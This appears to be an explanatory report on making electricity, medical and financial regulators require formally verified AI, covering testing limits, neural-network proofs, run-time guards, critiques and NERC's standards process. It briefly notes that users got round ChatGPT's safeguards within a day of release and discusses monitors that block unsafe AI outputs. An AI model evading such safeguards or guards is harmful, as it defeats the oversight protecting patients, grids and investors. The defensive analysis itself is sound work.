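# Requiring verified AI through sector regulators in utilities, medicine and finance

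## What verified AI is, and why sector regulators might require it

Verified AI is AI that engineers have shown to have a stated safety property by proof, or by an equally strong quantitative argument, rather than by testing alone. One proposal for making AI safer in high-stakes uses is for the existing regulators of electricity, medicine and finance to require such evidence before companies rely on an AI system. That would be a new use of the regulators' powers. As of December 2026, none of them appears to require formal verification of AI, which is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a precise specification of what it must or must not do.

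In each of these sectors, software already makes or suggests decisions that can do serious harm. A company that runs a transmission grid can relieve an overloaded line by opening and closing switches in its substations to reroute the power, but choosing which switches is hard because there are so many combinations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an AI assistant for a test network of 118 substations and 186 lines, which has up to 2^532 possible configurations. When the network enters an unsafe state, a neural network guides a search for switching actions that would relieve it. The assistant also checks whether the grid could then survive the loss of any single element, and a human operator chooses from the resulting list. The tools now in use are more modest. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has one that suggests switching strategies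 a day ahead for eight substations using conventional power-flow calculations, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). Switzerland's grid operator uses AI for a related task, deploying the reserve power that holds the grid at 50 hertz, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*.

In medicine, the iLet Bionic Pancreas sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and too much insulin can kill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the device. According to the FDA, its algorithm starts with only the user's body weight and then adapts, so nobody has to enter other dosing parameters. A rival product from the French company Diabeloop has a self-learning module.

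The financial case is newer. Robinhood, an American retail brokerage, announced in May 2026 that customers would soon be able to have AI agents trade shares for them, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The agent works from a separate account and can spend only what the customer puts there. Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer is ultimately responsible for the agent's trades, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026).

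### The regulators, and what they require now

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States. The standards apply to companies that own, operate or use the grid, so a duty concerning AI would apply to those companies, not the software's developer.

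The FDA decides whether most medical devices of any real risk, software included, may go on sale. Its device rules bind the manufacturer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees derivatives. Their rules on automated orders bind brokers, trading firms and trading venues, regardless of who wrote the algorithm.

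All of them have had to deal with AI lately, but none of that work has involved proof. NERC's most prominent AI-related work concerns AI as a user of electricity. FERC (2026) recorded in a July order that NERC pressed for near-term standards because of load growth it called "unprecedented in recent memory". Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the resulting draft would cover computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. These rules address the effects of data centres on the grid and do not cover AI that helps to run it.

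The FDA expects manufacturers to "verify" their software, but in device regulation the word covers ordinary testing and inspection against written requirements. In finance, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats wrote to the SEC in June to ask whether it had required or recommended guardrails for trading agents, including simple ones such as order-size limits and transaction logs.

### From test results to proof

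High assurance is evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system where failure would have severe consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give rough failure rates in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. An assured system might fail no more than once in a million demands, and the usual target for conventional critical computer-based control systems is less than once in a billion.

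Test results alone cannot support figures like these. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure, under the same conditions the system will meet in service. Those conditions can also change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. If human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, the record no longer applies. Tests can also miss failures that adversaries will find. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

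An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence may be tests, analysis of the design, operating history or proof, so the term does not indicate how strong the evidence is. A case that relies on tests at the critical step has all the weaknesses of those tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think the inner workings of machine-learned systems are too opaque for the understanding that a strong case needs. They propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with run-time guards, which are simple, separately verified components that check its outputs and block or replace unsafe ones. An unverified AI can then be part of a verified system, provided the argument covers the guards and the AI together.

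Methods of checking an AI system range from simple tests to mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 and 2 are ad hoc and standardised tests. Above them come automated searches for inputs that make the system fail, and then methods that would cover every possible input if they ran for ever. Level 8 methods also give a measure of how much they have left uncovered when they stop. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero also counts. At level 10, the proof is short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and verified AI falls roughly in that range.

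### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that carry a quantitative guarantee built from a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model formally describes the system's surroundings and how the system's actions change them. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

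For an insulin controller, the specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any week stays below a stated figure. The world model would contain equations for how the body absorbs insulin and food, with ranges wide enough to cover different patients and forgotten meals. The verifier would have to show that the limit holds for every patient and meal pattern within those ranges.

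Some useful specifications need far less modelling of the world. A rule that no single order may exceed a set size concerns only what a trading agent sends out, so a guard can enforce it without any theory of markets. Whether the agent obeys a rule against destabilising prices also depends on how other traders react. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between properties of a system's outputs and properties of their outcomes. This distinction matters to a regulator choosing what to require, because most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes, and verifying those requires someone to build and defend a world model. That is comparatively easy for the grid, because engineers know the physics of power flow well, even if they cannot predict the weather or demand as exactly.

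The certificate is only as reliable as the model it is based on. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a one-in-a-million chance of error per step and 100,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

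Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to express society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must set out their assumptions so that a regulator can challenge them, which is close to what sector regulators already do. They also note that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally strict certification, and argue that AI systems of equal consequence should meet standards at least as strict, with the burden of proof on the developer above some threshold of risk. Their passage on power grids, water supply and dams is mainly about protecting that infrastructure from accidents and cyberattack, and less about certifying the AI that might operate it.

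### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that would let an autonomous system operate only after a proof that it would stay within agreed limits. One sample specification allows the system at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Dalrymple aimed to show, in at least one narrow field, that a system with such guarantees could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. His examples included balancing an electricity grid, and his longer list of candidates included the control systems of medical devices.

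ARIA has since dropped the programme's plan for a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning, and put the money into general tools for verification. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the team no longer seemed worth funding. His leading idea for a first demonstration became a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

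In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann keeps grid balancing and medical-device controllers among the intended applications but starts with cybersecurity. ARIA therefore still supports verified AI in safety-critical uses, but the nearest product is verified software that protects a grid rather than a verified AI that runs one. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

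### The argument for going through sector regulators

The argument begins with the commercial worry that a verified system may cost more than an unverified one, or perform worse. Dalrymple listed this in 2024 among the objections that his programme had to answer. In his most hopeful scenario, though, systems with guarantees would need to deliver only somewhat more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI while the world worked to make advanced AI safe. On cost, he and his co-authors argued that a developer must pay for thorough testing again with each new system, whereas specifications and proof tools, once built, can serve many systems at a lower cost for each.

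Developments since then have favoured that reply but have not settled the question of performance. Ammann observes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she expects AI to change this. But ARIA cancelled the strand meant to show, in simulation, a verified controller outperforming uncertified ones. The programme's remaining application projects may still compare verified products with existing ones. Unverified systems do not always perform well. In grid switching, *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that AI methods from research competitions still fail in a significant fraction of scenarios, though its evidence for this dates from 2022.

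If verified systems do cost more or do less, buyers may not choose them unless required to. The electric grid offers indirect support for this, because even software that pays for itself can struggle to find a buyer there. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* (2026) covers programs, not necessarily AI, that recommend switching actions to grid operators. Studies credit such switching with savings of more than $100 million a year in PJM, a large regional grid in the eastern United States. But American utilities earn a return on capital investment and little or none on software, and most of the savings go to their customers. A utility that won't buy software shown to save money seems unlikely to pay extra for verification.

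Two examples count against this. Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was already keeping AI out, and customers there might want a guarantee. Robinhood's separate account is also a kind of safeguard, because it caps what an agent can lose. But such a cap is cheap and helps sell the service. The premise is most plausible for safeguards that are expensive, or whose benefit goes to someone other than the buyer.

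Sector regulators already control entry to some high-stakes uses. In medicine, for example, Diabeloop could not offer its dosing algorithm in the United States until the FDA cleared it (Indian Pharma Post, *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2*, January 2026). Insulet, another manufacturer, already had a dosing algorithm on the market for type 1 diabetes, but the FDA had to expand the algorithm's authorised uses before the company could market it for type 2.

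The FDA can keep an unverified product off the market, but grid and securities regulators would have to tell companies not to use one, because they regulate companies' conduct rather than approve products. NERC's rules for grid companies can miss changes in AI tools. A supplier's update to a model may alter how a tool behaves without changing the configuration record that NERC's security standards require, according to *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a commentary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. In securities, Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that Foster and Sherman asked the SEC what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duty, and whether existing law is sufficient or Congress needs to act.

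A mandate in these sectors would therefore create demand for verified AI without a new general AI law. FERC's Order No. 1920 is a modest precedent. It requires transmission companies to consider switching, among other alternatives, when they plan the grid, and Idaho National Laboratory credits it with making the technology a standard option in regulated planning. An obligation to consider something is much weaker than an obligation to use it, but FERC imposed this one without Congress having to pass a law about software. The sector route also looks better now than it did in 2024, because Dalrymple's original plan relied on a global consensus that Ammann no longer expects in time, whereas a single regulator can act within its own field.

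It would still need a way to judge what it received. Ammann gives the example of a regulator accepting a supplier's safety case, and notes that anyone who relies on a proof someone else produced needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use. Suppliers must also be able to verify the property that a rule demands. If none can, the rule amounts to a ban, and the regulator will soon face requests for waivers.

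## What can be verified about an AI system today

A regulator that wanted strong evidence about an AI system could ask for test results, or for a proof about the AI itself, about a guard around it, or about the ordinary software that connects it to the world. Suppliers can already produce each of these for some systems, but the four kinds of evidence differ enormously in how large a system they can cover and how much they leave to assumption.

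### How far testing can go

If a system passes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Suppose the system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. Its probability of passing all n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The tester can reject any value of p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The upper limit is the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 2.996/n. For a target of one failure in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials instead.

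*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where it often involves few runs because each is expensive. At very low failure rates, even good systems have difficulty passing. A system with a true failure rate of one in two million is twice as good as a one-in-a-million target, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 28 million. The tester could instead allow some failures and estimate the rate directly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the number of trials needed as at least (z/d)²p̂, where p̂ is the observed failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The one-in-two-million system would need about 7.7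 million trials, with a margin of error just small enough to show that it meets the target.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that testers also have to draw trials at random from the conditions the system will meet in service and judge every result correctly. They also describe a way to reduce the testing needed. If engineers who have examined the design are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of about 10n further hours without failure. Testing alone would support a prediction of roughly n hours, at even odds. But the prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, so this method works for a conventional guard but not for the opaque AI behind it.

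A developer may also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this like estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The classic estimate is the share of sightings whose species has been seen exactly once. The paper instead uses an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, updated during testing. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than ones based on the classic estimate.

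This would suit a regulator dealing with AI agents, because nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. The guarantee depends on test tasks following the same distribution as real ones, or differing from it in a known way. An attacker looking for weak points breaks that assumption. The limit also excludes failures already found, which the developer must fix or plan for separately.

### A proof about a small network

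Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can reason about the formula without trying every input. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6).

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the specification requires y to be at most 0.7. These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove that y stays within the limit for all of them.

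The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the formula. The quantity x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the first term is at most 0.5. The quantity x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the second term is at most 0.3. Adding the two gives an upper bound of 0.8, which is too high to prove the property.

The property is nevertheless true. The first term reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is 0.1, and the second reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.3. Interval arithmetic does not account for both terms using the same x₂. When the second term is positive, x₂ cancels out and y equals 2x₁ − 0.6, which is at most 0.6. When the second term is zero, y is at most 0.4. The true maximum is therefore 0.6.

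One remedy is to split the input range and check each piece separately. If x₂ runs from 0.1 to 0.2, the two terms are at most 0.5 and 0.2. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.3, they are at most 0.4 and 0.3. Both pieces give a bound of 0.7, which is just enough to prove the property. In general, the bound here is 0.6 plus the width of the x₂ piece, so four pieces would give 0.65. A good verifier has to choose its splits well. Splitting x₁ instead would not improve the bound, because the upper half of its range would still give 0.8.

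The other remedy is a tighter bound on the ReLU itself. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.3, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.75(z + 0.1). Substituting the line for the second term gives

y ≤ 1.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.375,

which is largest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.65. This proves the property in one pass, because the formula keeps x₁ and x₂ as variables and lets them partly cancel. Zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a well-established technique, preserve such connections in a similar way. They represent each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared terms that vary between −1 and 1.

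If the specification had been y ≤ 0.62, the straight-line bound would have failed to prove it, even though the property was still true. The verifier would have had to answer "unknown" or treat the positive and zero cases of the second ReLU separately. Splitting the cases gives the exact maximum here, but a network with k undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^k such cases. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means that whatever they prove is true but they cannot prove every true property.

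### Results from the verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do this. Thirteen tools took part. Eight teams had entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like the one above with systematic splitting. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

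| Network | Parameters | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Power flow on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

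A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformers, the same type of network as large language models, are tiny, with two or three layers. The winner still failed on more than a third of their problems because their attention mechanism involves more complicated functions than ReLU.

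Most image problems in the competition concern robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. Proving robustness does not show that the answer is correct. The collision-avoidance problems are closer to what a safety regulator would want, because they concern the advice a network gives across whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Solving them is feasible partly because the network has only five inputs.

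Networks that are easy to verify may be less accurate. One set of problems used classifiers trained to be provably robust. On a standard collection of small photographs, one design trained to withstand small pixel changes classified 84 per cent correctly, and a verifier could certify 66 per cent. When the design was trained to withstand changes four times as large, it classified 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could certify 35 per cent.

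A regulator would also need to know whether it can trust the tool's answers. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. Rounding errors can also change a borderline result, such as the bound of exactly 0.7 in the worked example, which holds in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that separate software can check, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for the same.

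### Power systems and medical controllers

The power-flow problems are based on a calculation that grid operators perform constantly to find the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking the grid's physical limits. These limits cover power balance, line flows, generator output and voltage. A neural network can approximate the answer quickly. The task in the competition is to determine whether the neural network's worst violation of the limits stays within a tolerance when demand varies around a known pattern. The winner proved that it does in 62 cases and found a counterexample in six.

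These results are useful, but each proof covers only demand patterns close to a single one, and the tolerance permits some violation. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports verifying models for larger grids, with up to 793 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads connect. Using the verifier's results during training cut the worst violations by a factor of 10 to 100, but eliminating them remains future work.

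*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) is more sceptical, noting that trained networks for such problems often perform orders of magnitude worse in the worst case than on average, and that screening them with verification tools takes a lot of computation and gives overly pessimistic results. One alternative is to use the network's output as a starting point and have a conventional solver finish the calculation. The guarantee then comes from the solver, so a poor starting point slows the calculation but doesn't make the result less safe. This looks like the more practical thing for a grid regulator to require, at least where there is time for the solver to finish.

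There is less evidence about verifying medical controllers, because the competition included no network that controls a medical device. The nearest equivalents were nine general control tasks, each with two to six state variables, in which the verifier had to show that a safe system would remain safe. The winner settled all 12 problems in that set. Verifying an insulin controller could take the same form, given a world model of the patient.

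### What can be proved about a large language model

A rule such as "the model never gives dangerous medical advice" is hard to verify because nobody has a precise definition of dangerous advice that covers every possible conversation. Even with one, there would be too many prompts to check. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the units of text it reads, has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try them all. The problem becomes more manageable if the permitted prompts follow a fixed pattern that the verifier can represent compactly, such as a form with a few fields.

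Researchers can prove some narrow facts about the inside of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on the first two attention layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. These bounds concern how the model distributes its attention, and a regulator can learn little from them about what the model will write.

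Small classifiers that screen text are easier to verify. One of the competition's problem sets used two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each, one to recognise requests for medical advice and the other to recognise users asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the verifier had to determine whether the classifier would give the same answer for every point in a region containing several rewordings. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but the property did not hold in 662 of them. The proofs also do not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into the numbers the classifier takes as input.

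Most of the properties that a supplier can state and prove about a product built on a language model are properties of the software around the model. For example, a supplier can prove that a trading agent's orders never exceed a set size, that a hospital assistant cannot write to a patient's prescription record, or that the output always follows a required format. These properties hold whatever the model produces, as long as its output can reach the outside world only through that software.

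### Run-time guards and the simplex design

The same idea can protect a physical system. In the simplex design, an unverified AI controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller as a fallback, and a guard selects which of the two controls the system at each step.

An insulin pump, for example, might have to keep a patient's blood glucose from falling below 70 milligrams per decilitre (the figures here are invented). The sensor reads 150 and may be wrong by up to 15, so the true level could be as low as 135. Half a unit of insulin from earlier doses is still acting, and one unit lowers this patient's glucose by at most 50, so the earlier insulin could bring the level down to 110. The guard can therefore allow a new dose of at most 0.8 units, which could lower it by another 40. If the AI proposes 1.2 units, the guard rejects the dose and the fallback takes over, perhaps by giving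 no insulin until the next reading.

Before allowing a dose, the guard must check that the fallback could still keep the patient safe afterward. Checking that glucose is above 70 now is not enough, because nobody can remove insulin from the body once it is given. Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback can still keep the system safe from that point on. To verify the design, they prove that the fallback keeps the system safe when it takes over in any recoverable state, and that the guard never allows an action that might lead out of those states. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe at every later step. The proof does not involve the AI, so the AI can be any size, and its maker can retrain it without invalidating the proof.

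Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related design in which the guard looks at least two steps ahead and switches to the fallback before the system can leave the recoverable states. Proofs for the AI controller therefore need to cover only a short period, which is much easier than predicting everything it might do over a year.

The proof does not show that the AI performs well. If the model proposed only absurd doses, the guard would reject them all and the pump would stay safe by using the fallback. Not every system has a convenient fallback. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders, which is why pre-trade controls work well as guards, but a grid operator who disconnects customers causes some of the harm the guard is meant to prevent. Even the pump cannot withhold insulin for long, and a real device would also need protection against high glucose.

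The proof also assumes that the sensors are accurate to within the stated error. If the pump's sensor were wrong by 40 instead of 15, the patient's true level would be 110, and the permitted dose of 0.8 units could lower it to 45. For self-driving cars, Bloomfield and Rushby regard this assumption as the main difficulty. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would have failed if it had relied on the same classifications.

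A guard can avoid this by using its own, simpler sensors, but it may then intervene too often or too abruptly, like a car that brakes hard for a cardboard box. Nuclear power stations address a similar problem with an intermediate system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. This system corrects most problems gently, so the shutdown system rarely has to act, but the safety case still depends on the shutdown system. Grid and medical devices could use the same arrangement. Their guards also have an easier task than a car's, because measuring a voltage or a glucose level is simpler than recognising a pedestrian, though voltage and glucose sensors can still fail.

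### Proofs about ordinary software

Guards are ordinary programs, and engineers have known for decades how to prove programs correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann also cites HACMS, a US military research programme that showed formal methods could remove exploitable bugs from software. The obstacle has been labour. The original seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. A guard can be much smaller, which is one reason to prove the guard rather than everything around it.

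AI is reducing the labour. Ammann reported that the success rate of AI provers on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and they have since far exceeded that. Proving software correct takes more work, because someone must state what each part of a program assumes and guarantees. *ConVer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes these statements and a conventional tool checks them. The best of three models succeeded on seven of 11 small but tricky programs, and the failures involved complicated relationships between parts of a program. On a harder set of 24, the share on which the method reached a result rose from 42 to 62 per cent. The models were small or inexpensive, so these figures probably understate what the strongest models can do.

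AI can also write the verification tools. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote almost all of vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, while two researchers at Stony Brook University directed it over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no answers that the organisers counted as wrong. This is a strong test record, but nobody has proved that vibecheck itself is correct.

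A regulator can rely on a computer-checked proof whether a person or an AI wrote it, because a small, well-examined program checks every step. Someone who understands the patient or the grid must still read the specification, because a useless system may satisfy it. For example, a guard that blocks every dose satisfies the rule "never allow a dose above the limit", and an AI asked for a provably correct guard might well produce something equally useless.

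### Andrew Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near term. His most basic objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models and not to the world. A model of anything complicated will be wrong somewhere, and nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact. If it allows for a range of possibilities that includes what really happens, the guarantee holds. A monitor can also watch for signs that the model no longer matches reality and hand control to the fallback.

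This reply is right in principle. The insulin pump's guard, for example, needs only an upper limit on the sensor's error, not the error itself. But the limit is an empirical claim that proof cannot establish, and a more cautious limit makes the system less useful. With an assumed error of e, the largest permitted dose is (55 − e)/50 units, which falls from 0.8 units for an error of 15 to 0.3 for an error of 40, and to zero at 55. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, wrote in a comment on Ammann's reply that the idea of useful models with this property was "risible". That seems too strong for systems whose physics engineers know well. Ammann considers the approach a good fit for electrical grids, less suitable where results depend on the behaviour of individual people, and unpromising for chatbots. By that standard, rules about the effects of trading on a market are among the hardest to verify.

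Dickson also objects that nobody has comparable proofs for physical systems. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Ammann points to existing or near-term uses in aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles. She concedes that the systems verified so far are simpler than those she has in mind, and that verifying them took a great deal of work.

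Dickson has the stronger argument if the claim is that a machine will never cause harm. Even the drone controller in the competition illustrates his point, because the proof covers a neural network that imitates the drone's motion, not the drone itself. But regulators rarely ask for unconditional guarantees. They could ask a company to prove that a system stays within its limits under stated assumptions, and to provide separate evidence for those assumptions. Ammann likewise replies that a guarantee need not mean a zero chance of failure. Her side still lacks a full-scale demonstration on a physical system that people depend on.

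Ammann has so far been closer to right than Dickson about whether AI will help in time. He accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications, which he considered harder. AI has progressed rapidly on proofs. *ConVer* shows AI writing specifications for the parts of small programs, but that is far from modelling a patient or a power grid, so his doubt about models and specifications remains reasonable.

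Dickson's last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a design cannot know whether the machine in front of them matches it. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie the proof to the system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Part of this is already possible for AI models. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way for a supplier to prove that an output came from a particular language model without revealing the model's parameters. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, checking such a proof takes about six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 processor threads in parallel, which is slow for a small and old model. The proof also shows only that the right model ran, not that its answer was safe. For a guard, the supplier can use a much simpler method and sign the verified program so that the device runs only that program. Someone must still inspect the hardware and sensors,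 as Dickson says, but sector regulators already have powers to inspect or audit the companies they oversee.

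## The electric grid: how a NERC standard could require verification

Grid companies used to follow NERC's standards voluntarily. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. Under that section, the standards are mandatory once FERC approves them. It would also be the legal basis for a rule requiring grid companies to verify AI.

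Such a rule would suit section 215, which defines "reliable operation" as keeping the bulk power system within thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance or equipment failure does not set off instability or cascading failures. This definition is already close to a specification for an AI controller. But Congress gave NERC and FERC no power to set standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services", so they might be unable to require proof that an AI will never energise a line while someone is repairing it.

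### From proposal to penalty

Anyone can propose a standard by sending NERC a standard authorization request, which explains the risk and what the standard should achieve. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts the request, it appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers from the industry, who write a draft and publish it for comment.

FERC can also start the process by ordering NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter". It did so for data centres in July 2026, as Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. But FERC does not write the standard, and it has to send back a proposal it disapproves of. FERC could order NERC to address verified AI, but the drafting team would decide what counts as verification.

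The companies that a standard would bind then vote on it. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), every segment of the industry has equal weight and no single interest can defeat a proposal. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) lists ten segments. A proposal passes if it wins two-thirds of the weighted vote and at least 75 per cent of the ballot pool returns a ballot. In one of the document's hypothetical pools, 250 transmission owners carry the same total weight as 10 regional grid operators, so each grid operator's vote counts as much as 25 transmission owners' votes.

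Five of the ten segments consist of companies that generate, transmit or deliver power. The other five include customers, power marketers and regulators. Suppose all ten carry full weight, the second group votes unanimously for a verification rule, and a share f of the power companies' vote also favours it. The weighted result is (5 + 5f)/10, which reaches the two-thirds needed to pass when f is one-third. The rule could therefore pass even if most power companies opposed it, but only if almost everyone else supported it. If the second group split evenly, five-sixths of the power companies' vote would have to be in favour.

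When FERC has ordered a standard, NERC's board has special powers to advance it even after a failed ballot. The board first invoked them in 2024, after the industry rejected a draft on solar, wind and battery equipment. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Henry cites the difficulties with that project and another on winter weather as reasons for reforming the whole standards process. The board accepted a set of reforms in February 2026, according to *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026).

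Under the reforms, a technical committee would vet proposals twice a year, and a body of about 24 members would replace the large voting pools. Curry reports in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that some companies worry about losing the pools' broad range of views. NERC scheduled a ballot on the necessary rule changes for October 2026, according to Texas RE (2026), the body that enforces NERC standards in Texas. The changes would leave both supporters and opponents of verified AI with fewer people to persuade.

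After a successful ballot, NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC, which can approve it only if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. That restriction could matter for verified AI if only one or two suppliers could meet the requirement.

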